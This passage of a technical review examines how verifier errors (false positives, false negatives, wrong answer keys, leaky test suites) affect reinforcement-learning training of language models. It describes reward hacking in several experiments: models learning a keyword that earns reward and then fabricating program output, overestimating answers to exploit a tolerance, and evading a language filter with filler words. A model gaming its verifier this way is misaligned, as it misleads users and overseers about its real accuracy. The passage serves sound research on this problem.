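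The forward correction changes the update in two other ways. Groups with identical verdicts now contribute to it. If the verifier rejects all eight answers and e₁ is 0.2, each answer receives −0.8, so training pushes the policy away from all of them. This adds little on average. Not subtracting the group mean also makes the expected update 8/7 times as long in groups of eight.

The other change comes from answer length. Cai and colleagues' code divides each answer's update by its number of tokens, so a constant reward no longer averages out. Subtracting a baseline b adds −b times the gradient of the average of 1/length, which pushes the policy toward longer answers. In ordinary GRPO, the group's advantages sum to zero, which largely cancels this push. Under the forward correction, a weak policy receives mostly negative weights, so the push remains. Longer answers may help a model that reasons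 step by step, but this effect is unrelated to the verifier's mistakes.

### Rates that vary

If error rates differ between prompts and the designer knows them, correcting the verdicts can fix errors that a learning rate and a baseline cannot. In the earlier example, J was 0.9 on algebra and 0.3 on geometry, and the verifier scored policy A, with 55% accuracy, above policy B, with 60%. Dividing the verdicts on each subject by that subject's J restores the correct order. It also reverses the verdicts wherever J is negative. The division multiplies the variance by about 11 on geometry and 1.2 on algebra. The program must also skip GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would cancel the correction because the correction is linear within each group.

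If the rates depend on the format of the answer, a correction can still affect training after normalization. In the format experiment of Cai and colleagues, separate rates would give an acceptance a reward of 1.07 for a safe format and 2.29 for a risky one, and the reward for a right answer would average 1 in both. Answers in the same group but in different formats would receive different rewards for the same verdict, and no learning rate or baseline can reproduce that effect. Both papers used either a single pair of rates for all prompts or a single running estimate of e₁, and both leave finer rates to future work. A single pair of rates also cannot correct for a wrong answer key, because J is negative only on the questions that the key gets wrong.

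## What real verifiers get wrong, and whether it depends only on correctness

When researchers flip verdicts at random, one pair of error rates describes the noise by construction. For the checkers, judges and test suites used in training, they have to measure how large the rates are and whether anything besides correctness predicts the errors.

### Measured rates

El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the rates of three reward models by showing them intact and altered solutions. Cai and colleagues counted the mistakes two verifiers made on 500 answers Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave to the MATH-500 problems. The table gives both sets of results as J. The last two rows assume that 52% of the 500 answers were correct, the untrained model's score on MATH-500.

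| Verifier | Task | e₀ | e₁ | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | Grade-school mathematics | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | Grade-school mathematics | 0.216 | 0.324 | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Programming | 0.53 | 0.233 | 0.24 |
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Language-model verifier | MATH-500 | 0.70 | 0.31 | −0.01 |

The assumption is necessary because Cai and colleagues report errors as shares of all 500 answers. The rule-based checker rejected 52 right answers (10.4%) and accepted no wrong ones. The language-model verifier rejected 81 right answers (16.2%) and accepted 168 wrong ones (33.6%). Gupta and Joshi repeat these percentages without saying that they are shares of the total. Reading them as error rates gives a J of 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model. But e₁ is the share of right answers that are rejected. If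 260 answers were right, the rule-based checker's 52 rejections would be a false-negative rate of 20%.

The language-model verifier comes out badly whatever the accuracy was. For an accuracy p, its index is

J = 1 − 0.336/(1 − p) − 0.162/p

This expression has a maximum of 0.035, at p = 0.41, so the verdicts carried almost no information about correctness on these answers. This agrees with the training results, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained far less from a language-model judge than from the rule-based checker.

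Other published figures need similar care. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% of which were correct. The false-negative rate e₁ is the share of correct answers that were rejected, so it also depends on how many answers the checker accepted. If it accepted 70% of all answers and all of those were correct, e₁ is 14%. If it accepted 30%, again all correct, e₁ is 47%.

Recall, the share of right answers that a checker accepts, is easier to convert because it equals 1 − e₁. In the survey, rule-based mathematics checkers have an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93, and at least 99% of the answers they accept are right. When right answers are not rare, e₀ for such a checker is close to zero, so J is close to 0.9. On general science questions, recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58, and J falls with it.

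Overall accuracy is a poor guide to J when right answers are rare, but even J can mislead if the test answers differ from those the policy writes. AceMath-7B-RM has a higher J in the table than Llama3.1-8B-ORM, so it should be the better training signal, but it did worse in every comparison among the uncorrected runs of El Mansouri and colleagues. The largest gap was for Llama-3.2-1B, which reached 52.5% with AceMath-7B-RM and 64.0% with Llama3.1-8B-ORM. A small calibration sample does not explain the reversal, because the difference in J is more than four times its standard error. These are single runs, but the calibration answers are a more likely cause than chance, since altered solutions may not resemble a small model's own mistakes.

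### Errors that follow the question or the answer

Problem difficulty is one predictor of verifier errors. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues studied language models that check answers without an answer key. Gupta and Joshi report that such a verifier rejected 49.0% of right answers in the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% in the easiest. If it also accepted 10% of wrong answers everywhere, J would be 0.41 on the hardest problems and 0.89 on the easiest. Right answers would still earn more in both groups, but the same gain in accuracy would raise expected reward more than twice as much on the easiest problems as on the hardest.

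If a verifier's false-negative rate varies with problem difficulty, its overall rate also changes as the policy improves. Suppose 90% of a weak policy's correct answers are to the easiest problems and 10% are to the hardest. The overall false-negative rate is then 5.4%. If the policy improves until its correct answers are split evenly between the two groups, the overall rate rises to 24.8%, even though the rate on each problem is unchanged.

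The false positive rate can drift further. In the same study, the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejected fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the answers came from stronger models, so e₀ rose from 0.32 to 0.83. When e₀ is 0.83, J is negative if the verifier also rejects more than 17% of right answers. The study compared different models, not stages of one training run, and its verifier had no answer key. Gupta and Joshi regard drift in verifiers that do have a key as a hypothesis.

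Verifier errors also depend on the form of the answer. One MATH-500 problem asked for the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure. The key was 448/15625, and the exact-match checker rejected the model's answer of 0.028672, which is the same number. On another problem, the language-model judge accepted a response that had copied the question wrongly and never gave a number. Neither mistake is random. The checker will reject that decimal every time, and a judge that accepts one response with no answer may well accept others.

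Configuration alone can change the error pattern. Gupta and Joshi describe another audit, by Xin, who tested four configurations of common mathematics checkers on the same reference answers, rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures on forms it was meant to handle. Xin also found that one setup accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct value is 10,000 or more, so this false positive depends on the question.

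Errors that different verifiers share are further evidence against independence. If nine judges each misjudged 25% of answers at random, a majority vote would be wrong only about 5% of the time. The survey cites a 2026 study in which nine leading judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. Their mistakes fall on the same answers, so something in the question or the answer must be causing them. The correlated errors that Xin found among answers to one prompt support the same conclusion.

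### A word that earns the reward

None of this shows how much such errors harm training. Egashira and colleagues tested that with sums of three to six decimal numbers, which a program can check exactly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a relative of GRPO, sampling four answers per problem, and added errors of a chosen kind to the checker. The table gives the share of 500 new problems that each model solved in a single attempt.

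| Errors in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random, e₀ = 0.2 | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Random, e₀ = 0.5 | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random, e₁ = 0.5 | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a certain polite opening | 64.3% | 54.3% |
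| Accepts any answer with a certain programming keyword | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points and OLMo's by up to 13.5. The last three verifiers did much more harm. Even the middling scores overstate how well they worked, because the untrained Qwen model already solved 53.3% of the problems when sampled less randomly. Repeated runs with three seeds gave the same pattern, as did a shorter experiment with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

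The two cases differ because maximizing reward guarantees right answers exactly when the verifier accepts some right answer more often than any wrong one. With random false positives at e₀ = 0.5, the verifier always accepts a right answer and accepts a wrong one half the time, so the condition holds. With the keyword, it always accepts both right answers and wrong answers containing the keyword, so a policy that is never right can earn the maximum reward.

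When right and wrong answers earn the same reward, the outcome depends on what else the model does when it uses the rewarded word. Models that learned to use the polite opening still did the arithmetic, mostly correctly, while models that learned the programming keyword wrote code they could not run and then made up its output.

Egashira and colleagues measured this with conditional advantage, the average advantage, under the exact checker, of the sampled answers that contain the rewarded pattern. A positive value means that answers with the pattern are right more often than the others in their groups. They then used ordinary three-word phrases as the pattern, with one training run of up to 300 steps for each. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of 10,240 answers by the untrained model. The table shows four examples with OLMo. The J column is a lower bound calculated from the share of answers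 that were wrong at the start, roughly 80%.

| Rewarded phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | J at the start | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the instructions | 12.8% | −0.13 | at least 0.84 | 2% |
| Accompanies a step of addition | 12.1% | 0.27 | at least 0.85 | 68% |
| Announces a check | 5.9% | −0.14 | at least 0.93 | 89% |
| Introduces the first sum | 5.1% | 0.21 | at least 0.94 | 72% |

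The first two verifiers have almost the same J but very different results. The model trained on the first one kept repeating its instructions and gave no answer, while OLMo trained with random false positives at a J of 0.8 reached 89.7%. The third phrase did no harm because the model stopped using it. Among phrases common enough to be reinforced, the sign of the conditional advantage distinguished the runs that collapsed from those that plateaued. Training plateaus once nearly every answer contains the phrase, because all the answers in a group then receive the same reward and the advantages are zero.

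### Weakening or removing the tie

If the programming keyword works only some of the time, a correct answer earns more on average than a wrong answer containing the keyword. When the verifier accepts such wrong answers 80% of the time, they earn 0.8 on average. A model that solves the problems as well as Qwen did after clean training earns about 0.86, only slightly more. At 50%, such answers earn only 0.5. Training was much slower at 80% but did not collapse completely, and at 50% it was close to training with the exact checker.

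The same arithmetic fits another experiment, in which the exact checker replaced the faulty one on some training steps. With the exact checker on every tenth step, using the keyword earns an average reward of 0.9, slightly more than an 86% accurate policy gets by solving problems, and training still collapsed. With the exact checker on every second step, using the keyword earns 0.5, and training did not collapse. For the harmless patterns, using the exact checker on one step in ten restored most of the lost accuracy.

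The condition does not account for whether the policy can find the winning wrong answer. With the same flawed verifier as before, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote the programming keyword during training. Its measured e₀ therefore stayed at zero, and it learned as it would have with an exact checker.

Accepting near misses is a more natural error, since many checkers allow for rounding. All answers inside the tolerance get the same reward as the right one, and accuracy levelled off. Egashira and colleagues then halved the tolerance by accepting errors on only one side, such as answers up to 10% too high. This verifier has a lower false-positive rate at the start, yet it trained worse models, especially with OLMo. The reason is that a model that can't reliably hit the right value gets more reward by systematically overestimating it. For example,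 suppose its results scatter evenly within 5% of a target value. If the target is the right value, half the results are accepted, but if it is 5% too high, all of them are.

False negatives, by contrast, did less harm than their measured rate suggested. One verifier rejected every answer in English, right or wrong, and almost all answers were in English at first. The measured e₁ was close to 1 and J was close to 0. Random errors at those rates would nearly stop learning, but both models improved after a delay. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that caused the language detector to make mistakes. Right answers in a form the verifier could accept still scored higher than every wrong answer, so the condition held throughout.

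Judges used in practice show the same weakness. The survey cites an experiment in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 81% accuracy means a J of 0.62. At that value, errors that depended only on correctness would slow learning but not reverse it. In another experiment, with a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts, five of ten runs on competition mathematics collapsed, and most of the false positives were empty responses.

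### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key makes J negative on its question, so the exact condition fails there. Zhu and Kang replaced correct keys with wrong answers from a language model. Gupta and Joshi say these answers came from the model being trained, while Egashira and colleagues say they came from a different model. Accuracy averaged over five mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points lower than with clean training when 10% of the keys were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. The damage was greater with two or more tries per problem, where the trained models solved fewer problems than the untrained one.

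A loss of about ten points is small for training in which every key is supposed to be wrong. Most of the reasoning that earned the reward may have been sound, as with the known wrong answers that Shao and colleagues rewarded. Zhu and Kang also found that 16.4% of the labels they had built to be wrong were correct, because the original key was incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent form. An experiment that counts such labels as noise overstates how much noise training can withstand.

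The forward correction did not help, even with the true error rates. To see why, suppose half the keys are wrong and, on those questions, 10% of the policy's wrong answers match the key. Over all questions, e₁ is 0.5 and e₀ is about 0.05, so J is 0.45, but this averages questions with a J of 1 and questions with a J of −0.1. The forward correction gives every accepted answer a weight of 0.5 and every rejected one −0.5, so on a question with a wrong key, it still rewards the answer in the key and penalizes the right one.

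Re-checking the answer keys was the only remedy that worked in Zhu and Kang's experiments. They also found annotation errors outside the laboratory, in 62% of a sample of problems that ask for database queries.

### Errors that act like random ones

Some real errors depend on the answer but do little harm when the policy can't learn a common feature that triggers them and the verifier still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones on each question. Egashira and colleagues built one such case by accepting wrong answers whose length fell within a narrow interval. A model can't easily control its length to within a few words, and in most settings e₀ stayed below 0.3 and training was only slower. The exception was an interval around 300 tokens, the length the model's answers already tended toward.

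Weak test suites are the most important natural example. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports a controlled experiment with hypotheses and margins of error fixed in advance. Two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model were trained with GRPO on the same 250 Python problems, with the same five seeds and 400 steps. One copy was rewarded using the original tests, about three per problem, and the other using about 105 different tests per problem. The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points. On new problems, the model trained with them was only 0.20 points worse, and the experiment ruled out a gap larger than 0.75 points at 95% confidence.

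A buggy program that passes a fixed test suite gets the same reward as a correct one, just as in the keyword experiments, but the two cases differ in what the accepted programs have in common. In the largest group of accepted wrong programs, all 55 were different, and none showed signs of deliberately evading the tests. The untrained model was already writing the same wrong outputs. The false-positive share did not grow over the 400 steps in this model or a second one, and it declined in a third. Rewarding a particular bug in one problem does not teach the policy a habit that carries over to other problems.

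The inflated reward also overstates how different the two verifiers were. As a rough calculation, suppose that 47.57% of the 8.37 points went to real bugs, the same share as for the leaked reward, that the rest went to sound programs the stricter tests wrongly rejected, and that the policy was right 60% of the time. The weak suite then had an e₀ of about 0.10 and a J of 0.90, while the strict suite had an e₁ of about 0.07 and a J of 0.93. With J values this close, the two verifiers should train the model at almost the same speed.

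The errors were spread very unevenly across problems. Before training, an audit sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed only the weak tests. These counts predicted well which problems would later leak reward (a rank correlation of 0.80). A single e₀ would therefore describe the suite poorly, though a policy that is always right is still the best one as long as J is positive on every problem. The model may have learned less on new problems of the leaky kind, but the other two models did not clearly show the same effect.

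These were small models on short problems. An audit that the paper cites found that 25% to 28.5% of tasks in two larger programming benchmarks accept at least one wrong solution. The audit searched for wrong programs that pass, so this figure is not an estimate of e₀. It is more relevant to the exact condition, though, because one wrong answer that always passes is enough to create a tie. Whether the tie matters depends on whether a policy finds that answer and whether the same trick works on other tasks.

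False negatives from rule-based checkers are the other common error that mostly slows training. A policy can often avoid them by changing its format, as models did when they learned to put answers in the box the checker expects. Learning to do this takes time, though. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which a model trained with a rule-based checker ended at 51.82%, against 54.46% when a small language model rechecked the rejected answers.
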